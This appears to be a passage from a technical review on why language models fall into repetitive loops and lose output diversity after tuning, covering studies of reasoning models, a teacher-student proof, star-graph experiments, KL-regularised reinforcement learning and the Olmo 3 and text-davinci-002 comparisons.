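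Models trained on the same text can differ in how often they loop, so the data doesn't decide everything. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 existing models. He gave each model two random tokens, took the most probable next token, then repeated the process with only the latest two tokens as input. He did this from 96 starting pairs and counted how often the model ended up producing one token forever. Among four small models trained on The Pile, a large public text collection, this happened from 43% of the starts for Pythia-160M, 5% for GPT-Neo-125M and none for the other two. Pythia models did this more often than GPT-Neo models at every size tested. Most of these models tended toward the same token, a line break, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it.

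This is weak evidence against the data account, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. He compared finished models rather than training any, so the study can't refute an experiment that changed the training data. The models also differ in their training schedules and tokenizers. His test gives a model only two tokens of context, and in related work the effect vanished in four of six models once they had sixteen. Nobody has established how the test relates to loops in ordinary outputs. He also compared a Pythia model with a version trained on The Pile with near-duplicate texts removed, and found almost no change (46% and 43% of starts). But that version went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which brought some repetition back. At most, the study shows that models of the same size trained on the same corpus can differ in their tendency to repeat.

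### Loops in open reasoning models

Better instruction data and larger models had already made loops less common by the time of Li and colleagues' study, but reasoning models brought them back. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. For each problem they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty for repetition. They counted loops with their strict rule, which requires a run of 30 tokens to occur at least 20 times. Other strict thresholds gave similar rates and nearly the same ranking of models.

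| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within a family, smaller models loop more, but size doesn't explain all the variation. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops about nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size, and more often than OpenThinker3-1.5B, which is about a twentieth of its size. These models were trained differently, and we can't tell from the table which difference in training matters.

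The gap between OpenThinker3 and its teacher is more informative, because a student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. The smaller student loops more than seven times as often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that much of the looping comes from errors in learning, meaning systematic differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the student learns.

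Most models also looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared loops at temperature 0 on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% to the easy ones. Only the Phi-4 models, which tend to loop after giving the answer, looped more on the easy problems. Their developers had trained them on text from a different teacher, an OpenAI model, but Pipis and colleagues did not test whether this was the reason.

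The researchers repeated part of the study on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with the Qwen and OpenThinker3 models. Smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teacher. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found fewer loops in larger models, using a different definition. It counted how often a model, in failed attempts at AIME problems, returned to a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. Some loops remained when the model sampled its tokens, so greedy decoding does not cause all of them.

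Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several instruction-tuned models that do not write long chains of thought. Similarly, Duan and colleagues found that loops of whole sentences were much more common in reasoning models than in base or instruction-tuned models, although loops of digits were equally common in all three.

### Giving the student's text to the teacher

A loop could arise because the text so far leaves no good way to continue. To test this, Pipis and colleagues cut off looping outputs from OpenThinker3-1.5B and had both that model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue them.

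The experiment began with the problem about sorting twelve letters into two-letter words, with the text cut just before the final loop. From that point, the teacher did not loop under greedy decoding and made substantial progress. GPT-5 then checked whether each of 50 continuations sampled from each model contained at least one item from a list of key insights.

A different problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student correctly works out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in the even positions. It then fixes the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the other three even positions to add up to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which is not allowed. The student notices the contradiction and restarts the argument, but repeats the same mistake several times. It eventually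 gets past this point by making a new mistake, and begins to list sets of three digits that add up to 17. It finds all three sets, but instead of counting them and moving on, it repeats "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" until it reaches its length limit.

Pipis and colleagues cut this text at the contradiction and in the final loop, and again sampled 50 continuations from each point. GPT-5 checked whether the continuations from the contradiction corrected the mistake and whether those from the final loop counted the sets correctly. The table gives the number of successful continuations for both problems.

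| Where the continuation starts | Student, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, before the final loop | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, at the contradiction | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, in the final loop | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

The text before the letter-pair loop could evidently be continued without looping, since the teacher usually did so. Something about the student must therefore be part of the cause. But the teacher has more than twenty times as many parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the student's size from that of flaws in its training.

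The teacher also got stuck when it continued from the final divisibility loop. All five of its greedy continuations repeated the student's line, although it had corrected the mistake and solved the problem every time from the earlier cut. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a long, confused text may itself lead a model into a loop, or that the teacher has learning errors of its own. Self-reinforcement would also fit this result, because the text given to the teacher already contained the repeated lines.

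The student's own results differ greatly between the two problems. At temperature 1 it counted the sets correctly in 27 of 50 continuations, even though they started inside the loop. It could do the step, but greedy decoding hid this. On the letter problem it found a key insight in only 8 of 50 continuations at the same temperature, and in one at temperature 0.7. Although the loops look alike, a lack of ability explains the letter loop much better than the counting loop. The counts come from two hand-picked outputs and one automatic judge, so they don't show how common either case is.

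### How a hard step can lead to a loop

Suppose a teacher usually takes a useful step, such as writing the next line of a proof, and sometimes takes an easy one, such as restating a known fact. Pipis and colleagues proved that a student may still come to favour the easy step if it cannot tell which useful step fits which situation.

Let there be n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training text. In situation i, the teacher takes the useful step aᵢ with probability 1 − p and the easy step a₀ with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁, …, qₙ for the useful steps. Next-token training minimises the average of −ln(probability) over what the teacher actually did, which is

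loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p) ÷ n) × Σ ln qᵢ

where the sum runs over the n useful steps and all the probabilities, including q₀, add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss. The rate at which the loss falls as a step gains probability must therefore be the same number, μ, for every step:

p ÷ q₀ = μ and (1 − p) ÷ (n × qᵢ) = μ

This gives q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). Adding up all the probabilities gives (p + 1 − p)/μ = 1, so μ = 1. The result is

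q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) ÷ n

The loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so there is no other minimum.

The student gives the easy step exactly the teacher's probability, but divides the probability of the useful step among n candidates. With p = 0.3:

| n | Easy step | Each useful step | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | useful |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | useful, but right only half the time |
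| 3 | 0.30 | 0.23 | easy |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.14 | easy |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 | easy |

Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. For p = 0.3, this happens when n is 3 or more. With greedy decoding, the teacher would always take the useful step. If the easy step leaves the student in much the same situation, greedy decoding picks it again, and a loop begins. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, but it comes only from how the probabilities are divided.

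Raising the temperature breaks up loops by making the easy step less likely. With the same numbers and n = 5, the easy step's probability falls from 90% at temperature 0.2 to 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. But the correct useful step has a probability of only 14% at temperature 1, and no temperature can raise it above one in six, because the student still can't distinguish it from the other four.

In a language model, a step is a run of many tokens, and its probability is the product of their probabilities. Training on tokens therefore also trains the probabilities of whole steps, and Pipis and colleagues argue that the result carries over to language models. A real student can usually tell situations apart at least partly, in which case the correct step keeps more of its probability and the easy step is chosen less often.

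### The star-graph experiment

To see whether this happens in a trained network, Pipis and colleagues adapted a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024). The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several separate paths lead outwards from a central point, the root. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the end point of one path, the goal. It has to write the path from the root to the goal. Every point after the root has only one way onwards, so the only real choice is which path to take at the root.

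A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, ends up choosing that path at random when trained in the usual way. During training, the model predicts each point from the correct points before it. It quickly learns to follow the single connection onwards, which predicts nearly the whole path without using the goal. It can then learn to look ahead only from the choice at the root. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds the same chance-level performance on graphs of several sizes. Hu, Ahn and colleagues proved in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that once a model has perfected this shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a count is odd or even). Researchers conjecture that parity is hard to learn with the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks.

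Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict the path without seeing its earlier points, which is called teacherless training. This made the shortcut useless, and these models could solve the puzzle. The networks were therefore large enough, and the obstacle was how they were trained.

Pipis and colleagues made the paths more like a chain of thought by adding a start point before the root and training transformers with about 85 million parameters on two million random walks. At each point, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy because the model only has to copy the start point from the prompt, while choosing among the five paths at the root is hard.

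A perfect learner under greedy decoding would walk straight to the goal. The trained model moved back and forth between the start and the root many times, then took an arbitrary path, so it reached the right goal no more often than by chance. At the root, it divided the probability of moving forward about equally among the five paths, much as the proof predicts. It also assigned a higher probability to returning to the start than the training walks did, which the proof does not predict. In a closely related experiment, the probability of returning was too high at 94% of visits to the root, and averaged 0.35 instead of 0.30.

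In that version, the training walks included exploration. At the root, they took the correct path with probability 0.5, a wrong one with probability 0.2 and the way back to the start with probability 0.3. The trained model almost never reached the goal at temperature 0, but did so more often as the temperature rose, because it could try several paths. It remained inefficient, with walks at temperature 1 having an average length of 105.5, compared with 24.8 for a perfect learner. Similarly, OpenThinker3 stops looping at high temperatures but still writes much longer answers than its teacher.

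With shorter paths, the same kind of model learned to choose correctly at the root. Under greedy decoding, it still went back to the start a few times, but then reached the goal almost every time. Making the hard step easier removed most of the looping without changing the network's size.

### Loops without a hard step

Pipis and colleagues also produced loops in a task with no hard step. In this version, each training walk followed a randomly chosen path, out of five, to its end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. The model only had to learn to give each path a probability of 0.2.

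The model came close, but its small errors were consistent from one visit to the next. The path to which it gave a slightly higher probability at the root was the same on 96.7% of consecutive visits. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore looped, taking the same wrong path repeatedly. At temperature 1, the average length was 44.7, compared with 27.7 for a perfect learner, so randomness corrected these small errors much better than the large ones in the earlier task.

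Greedy decoding partly causes the loops at temperature 0 in this task. Paths in the training walks were chosen at random, so even a perfect learner would give five paths equal probability and have no reason to switch between them. Pipis and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test in which the training walks were less likely to repeat a path. A perfect learner would then never take a path twice under greedy decoding. When the training lowered the probability of a tried path by 0.1, the trained model still ranked the same path highest on 61.6% of consecutive visits. But it looped much less and nearly always reached the goal, which suggests that training on text that returns to old ideas less often would help.

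The two causes can also act together. Suppose the training walks take the correct path half the time and otherwise choose one of four wrong ones, so each wrong path has a probability of 0.125. After trying a wrong path, a student may recognise that it has tried it but be unable to tell the others apart, so it divides the remaining 0.875 among them. With five paths in the graph, each of the other four gets about 0.22, and greedy decoding tries a new one. With ten paths, each of the other nine gets about 0.10, and greedy decoding returns to the path that already failed. The trained transformers looped a little with five paths and much more with ten.

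Self-reinforcement can make loops from either cause harder to leave. In two looping outputs from OpenThinker3-1.5B, the probability of the most likely token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by replacing one in a thousand training walks with a walk that went back and forth between the start and the root. The probability of going back had been about 0.3, but after this change it climbed towards 1 as a loop went on. The model had learned that a walk that has looped for a long time is probably one of the few that never stop. Repetition in pretraining text could have a similar effect on real models, but the researchers did not examine any pretraining data.

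### Failing to learn and being too small

After ordinary training, the star-graph model picks the right path at the root no better than chance, at any temperature. By the definitions used here, this looks like a capability limit of the trained model. A network of that size may still be able to do the task, since Bachmann and Nagarajan got networks to solve the original puzzle by training them differently. The loop might therefore be avoidable without a larger network.

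For real reasoning models, both explanations remain possible. Pipis and colleagues think limited size plausibly explains why smaller models in a family loop more, but they also think many of the errors are unnecessary. They suggest, but have not tested, adding short hints to a teacher's text where the student predicts it badly, so that a small model can learn from it more easily. If a student of the same size looped much less after training on this text, size could not have been the main cause.

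The proof also requires the easy, repetitive step to occur in the training text. If p = 0, the student gives it no probability, and greedy decoding never picks it, however hard the useful step is. This could explain why instruction-tuned models loop less, because their training text contains fewer restatements and fresh starts. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) provides a more direct comparison by training three models to review stories on fourteen criteria, either on scores and reviews alone or with written reasoning before them. Models trained without the reasoning nearly always finished their reviews. In the six runs with reasoning, 88.6% of the 4,007 failed outputs contained loops. About 96% of the loops occurred on three criteria that involve going through the story and listing things. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the loop rate from 14.5% to 4.5%, but agreement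 with the reference scores also fell slightly. The reasoning also made the outputs longer, which gave the models more room to loop, so repetitive steps in the training text may not be the only cause.

None of these experiments shows an alignment failure, because none tested whether the model could tell that the user wanted it to move on. But they do show that a loop is not evidence of one. In the proof, the student that gets stuck has the lowest loss it can reach without telling the situations apart, and more training on the same text would not change its probabilities. Pipis and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can have the same problem, because it roughly amounts to training a model on the best of its own attempts, which may still contain steps it can't learn to choose reliably. They did not test this, and Liquid AI's loop rate fell sharply after reinforcement learning.

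## Comparing base and tuned models

Developers of open models sometimes release a checkpoint from every stage of training. Comparing these checkpoints is a good way to study mode collapse, because researchers can give each one the same prompts and see at which stage the answers became alike. Suppose a base model offers many good names for a café by the sea, and its tuned version nearly always offers "The Salty Anchor". The base model had learned the other names, so a gap in pretraining can't explain the collapse. But the tuned model may have lost the ability to produce them during tuning, and only tests on the tuned model can rule that out.

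### How training can narrow a model's answers

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's answers by training it to imitate examples. If one teacher wrote nearly all the examples, mostly in one style, a model that learns perfectly from them will also produce mostly that style.

In reinforcement learning, developers often combine the score for each answer, called the reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For simplicity, assume that this is the base model. Training then tries to maximise

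J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β × KL

where π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer a, r(a) is the reward for that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the base model's probabilities π₀(a):

KL = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a))

It is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

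As in the proof about easy and useful steps, the rate of change at the best point must be the same number, c, for every answer:

r(a) − β ln(π(a) ÷ π₀(a)) − β = c

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same formula and notes that J has only one maximum.

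Suppose the base model gives "The Salty Anchor" a probability of 0.6 and "Low Tide" 0.4. If both names earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so they are still 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. If the rewards differ slightly, say 1 and 0.9, a penalty weight of β = 0.05 raises the first name's probability to 0.92, and β = 0.01 raises it above 0.9999.

A collapse can also happen when the names are equally good but the reward favours familiar text. Let the reward be

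r(a) = s + α ln π₀(a)

where s is the same quality score for both names and α says how much familiarity counts. Putting this into the formula gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)^(1 + α/β)

so training raises the base probabilities to a power above 1. If α is twice β, the power is 3. The two names then have weights of 0.6³ = 0.216 and 0.4³ = 0.064, which rescale to about 0.77 and 0.23. With a power of 10, the first name gets 0.98. This is the same operation as lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers and training has built it into the weights. If human raters slightly prefer wording that they have seen before, a reward based on their ratings could have this effect without anybody intending it.

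### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the formula that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer with a nonzero probability in the base model keeps a nonzero probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the usual objective causes collapse even when training optimises it correctly. The two papers disagree mostly about what "collapse" means. In the example above, "Low Tide" keeps a probability of about 0.00003 when β is 0.01, which is more than zero but so low that a café owner would almost never see the name.

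GX-Chen and colleagues find that the optimum is concentrated under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers. The formula shows how equal rewards can cause this. Suppose the base model gives a common correct solution 50% of the time, a rare correct one 1% of the time and wrong answers the rest of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.1, the common solution rises to 98% and the rare one to 2%. Training removes nearly all the errors but keeps the 50-to-1 ratio between the correct solutions, so sixteen samples will usually contain only the common one.

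GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, rescales the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to all high-reward answers. They report that this improved both diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. Changing the reward can work because, in the formula, adding −β ln π₀(a) to each good answer's reward cancels its base probability, so all equally good answers end up equally likely.

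*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the average-reward term in the objective. Maximising this average alone does not preserve slightly worse answers, and the KL penalty only counteracts the narrowing. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards.

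These results describe where training would end if it ran to completion. Real training stops earlier, so the formulas can't predict how much diversity a particular model will lose. But the results show that successful training can make a model's outputs less varied even when the network is able to represent more varied ones.

### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3

Earlier studies had blamed different stages of training. According to Karouzos and colleagues, researchers had traced lost diversity to DPO in story writing, to the reward step in other creative tasks and to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all descended from one base model, along three branches:

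- Think learned from the reasoning of two teachers, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct started from the Think checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. It then trained on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different kinds of reward.

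The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions about values. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance between answers at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over all tasks.

| Branch | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
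| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with about the same diversity but lost it at different stages. The −38 for Instruct is the net change from the base model. Instruct training started from a Think checkpoint that had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and supervised fine-tuning then made the answers more varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the distance was 0.353 for the base model, 0.119 for the Think checkpoint and 0.327 after the Instruct training. Supervised fine-tuning therefore lowered diversity with one dataset and raised it with another.

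DPO and reinforcement learning had similarly inconsistent effects on diversity. In the Instruct branch, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on one code task but added 21% on GSM8K, where reinforcement learning then removed 37%. In the Think branch, reinforcement learning slightly increased diversity on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that each stage's effect depends on how much diversity the previous stage left. Think had little left for DPO to remove, while Instruct still had some.

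The RL-Zero models are weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone does little harm to diversity, because most of them improved little, and a model that has barely changed will naturally keep its variety. On GSM8K they solved between 50% and 61% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception, a variant that trained for longer on code, raised its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its answers were still slightly more varied than the base model's. None of the RL-Zero models had a KL penalty, so a penalty is evidently not necessary for keeping diversity in training runs of this length.

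Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more teachers when diversity matters. Their results fit this advice but don't test it directly, because the Think and Instruct datasets differ in more than the number of teachers. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten. The study also covers only one model family at one size.

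### Suppressing the reasoning

The Think models reason before they answer, which might itself make their answers alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model went straight to its answer. They conclude that this restored no diversity on any task, and that the collapse is therefore in the model's weights.

Their measurements for mathematics, code and questions about values support this. The distance on GSM8K went from 0.051 to 0.052, compared with 0.172 for the base model. On HumanEval it fell from 0.117 to 0.060. But their results for summaries contradict the general claim. The table gives the embedding distance for three summarisation tasks and how often a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the model's summary to a reference summary.

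| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts), distance | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news), distance | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news), distance | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| TL;DR, judged better | 26.0% | 38.2% | 12.5% |
| CNN/DailyMail, judged better | 47.7% | 97.8% | 49.6% |
| XSum, judged better | 26.7% | 96.0% | 73.9% |

Without the reasoning, the Think model recovered 84% of the lost distance on TL;DR, 69% on CNN/DailyMail and 21% on XSum. Its summaries also became much worse. The extra variety may be among good summaries, bad ones or both, and average distances don't show which. One could find out by measuring the distance only among summaries that the judge rated highly.

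An empty reasoning section is also an unusual input for a model trained on millions of full ones, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. A drop in quality under these conditions could be a robustness failure, which would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Tuning can reduce variety by removing wrong answers, which is usually the aim. However, Karouzos and colleagues report that 57% to 64% of the variety lost on mathematics is lost among correct answers. For MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they report 38%.

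The MBPP figure is hard to reconcile with the published averages. The average distance among all answers fell by 0.202, from 0.291 for the base model to 0.089 for Think. Among correct answers it fell by 0.132, from 0.196 to 0.064, which is 65% of the drop among all answers. Part of the mismatch may arise because the distance between correct answers can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers. The base and tuned models solve different problems, so their averages for correct answers cover different sets. The HumanEval estimate has a similar weakness because the base model solved so few of its problems.

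The result also depends on how difference is measured. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs by splitting each program's syntax tree into small parts and measuring how many parts each pair of programs shared. Correct programs from the tuned model, Think, were much more alike than those from the base model. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance was 0.59, down from 0.93 for the base model.

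Stories have no correct answer, so they can't be filtered for correctness. In 16 attempts, the base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 different stories and Think wrote 2.6, but the judge preferred Think's story to the base model's in 97.3% of comparisons. These results show that the base model can write varied stories but not that it can write many good ones, and the ability condition for mode collapse requires both.

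### What sixteen attempts add

A single attempt tests how reliable a model is. To better estimate what the model can do at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. The table gives Karouzos and colleagues' results for the base and Instruct models.

| Test | Base, 1 attempt | Instruct, 1 attempt | Base, 16 attempts | Instruct, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
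| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.0% | 80% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Competition geometry | 20.5% | 42.6% | 50.3% | 63.3% |
| MBPP (code) | 23.9% | 37.8% | 54.0% | 53.2% |
| HumanEval (code) | 1.6% | 81.2% | 14.0% | 98.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 10.0% | 8.1% | 28.5% | 19.6% |

On GSM8K, tuning mainly made an existing ability reliable. The base model could solve nearly every problem that the Instruct model could, but often needed several attempts. On geometry and HumanEval, the base model stayed well behind even with repeated attempts. On MBPP, it went from far behind to slightly ahead as attempts increased, but its 0.8-point lead is only four of the 500 problems.

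A base model can overtake a tuned one when both get more attempts per problem, if tuning makes success more reliable on some problems and rarer on others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, while the tuned model solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model is expected to solve 54% of the problems and the base model 10%. With 16 attempts, the base model is expected to solve 81% and the tuned model 60%.

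Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning ability beyond that of the base model. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, they found that base models outperform models trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards when both get many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) likewise reports that pass@k often falls while single answers improve, and that models often also lose skills they had before. On this view, such training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but may prevent it from finding others.

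One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that a model can get a short answer right by luck if it has enough attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 63% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts, but only a 1.6% chance in 16. Lucky successes are much rarer when the reasoning is checked as well as the final number, or when the tasks are programming problems with thorough tests.

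The loss may also come from a particular training objective. *The Choice of Divergence* argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to the usual KL penalty, and GX-Chen and colleagues report better results after changing the rewards. With 16 attempts, Karouzos and colleagues' figures don't show a general advantage for base models, since the Instruct model remained ahead on three of the five tests above. Much larger samples could change the order in either direction.

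Even if the base model clearly outperforms the tuned model, that doesn't show whether the tuned model has lost an ability or uses it less. The Instruct branch regained a median of 40% of the diversity that its starting checkpoint had lost, so at least some of the collapse was reversible. But the training used millions of examples, which could have taught the model new answers as well as restored old ones.

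Low diversity also makes repeated attempts less useful. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers, a common technique, raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the same technique lowered the score of every model that Karouzos and colleagues discuss, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

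### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a well-known early report of mode collapse, attributed it to the wrong training method. The blog post, by a writer using the name janus, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, with the older base model davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time at temperature 1, roughly that there is no one answer. It often assigned more than 99% probability to a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42.

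Low temperature alone doesn't explain the collapse. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. When janus rewrote part of the reply about bugs, the model adjusted to the change and then usually returned to the same ending. The switch from 42 to 97 also doesn't fit the power formula above, which makes the most probable answer more probable but never changes the order of the answers.

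The post's title originally included "due to RLHF". In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model trained on people's judgements supplies the reward. Janus added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people had rated highly. Janus had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had questioned whether it was trained with RLHF. The observations about the model's behaviour remained valid, but they were no longer evidence about RLHF.

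A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. Text-davinci-003 did not share text-davinci-002's preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities were not consistently more evenly spread (higher entropy) than those of the two tuned models.

The first version of this comparison used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002, and the post then switched to that model. The 2022 post has the same problem because its main comparisons were with davinci. Differences between davinci and text-davinci-002 may therefore come from pretraining as well as tuning.

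Davinci also reproduced one of the supposed signs of collapse. Janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a lawyer for a chatbot by having the narrator leave. In the later test, davinci ended the story the same way in six of ten continuations and repeated itself in three. However, the test used a temperature of 0.3, which reduces variety in any model.

The later post describes its evidence as limited and doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of repeated outputs. One commenter reported that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poems than text-davinci-002, and argued that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. A model may have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. The post's writers had tried to compare whole texts with embeddings, but gave up because similar texts had embeddings that were far apart. They added that the GPT-4 technical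 report, published after their post, showed lower entropy in an RLHF model.

Olmo 3 makes such mistakes easier to avoid because its developers published the data and a checkpoint for each stage. Its Think branch lost most of its output diversity in supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. If only the base and final models had been available, researchers might well have blamed reinforcement learning again.

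### A comparison that found no significant difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that instruction tuning and RLHF do not cause the typical style of AI writing. He had 13 existing models each write 1,000 texts at temperature 0.7, using 15 essay prompts. He then counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into", and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human text. A ratio of 1 means a model uses a feature as often as people do. The models included four pairs, each with a base model and a tuned model.

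| Pair | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect. None of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't make the problem worse. But the ratio rose substantially in three of the four pairs, and the averages are too noisy to support a conclusion either way because a few features dominate them. The tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as its human reference text did, and this one feature makes up more than four-fifths of its average. Since the test can't detect even a thirteenfold increase, it provides little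 evidence that the ratio didn't increase.

The Mistral pair is also mismatched, with version 0.3 of the base model and version 0.2 of the tuned one. More importantly, the ratios measure how far a model's style is from human style, not how much its answers differ from one another. A model could use headings in every text and still write about many different ideas. Mahapatra accepts that alignment training may reduce diversity on standard measures, so his results don't contradict those for Olmo 3.

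### Model size and mode collapse

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models have more diverse outputs before tuning but collapse more after tuning. If this holds generally, mode collapse is unlikely to be caused by a lack of ability, since the larger models had more variety before tuning. Looping, by contrast, is more common in the smaller models within a family.

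Other evidence on size is mixed, and most of it concerns something slightly different. Karouzos and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones. Mahapatra found no clear relationship between size and style across his models (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.49). But his models came from different families with different training, and the sizes of the commercial ones aren't public, so he could easily have missed a trend within a family.

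*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) tested how much worse tuned models answer when they are barred from using a common word or punctuation mark. Completeness fell by 25.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 34.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The drop is a robustness failure under an artificial rule, not mode collapse.

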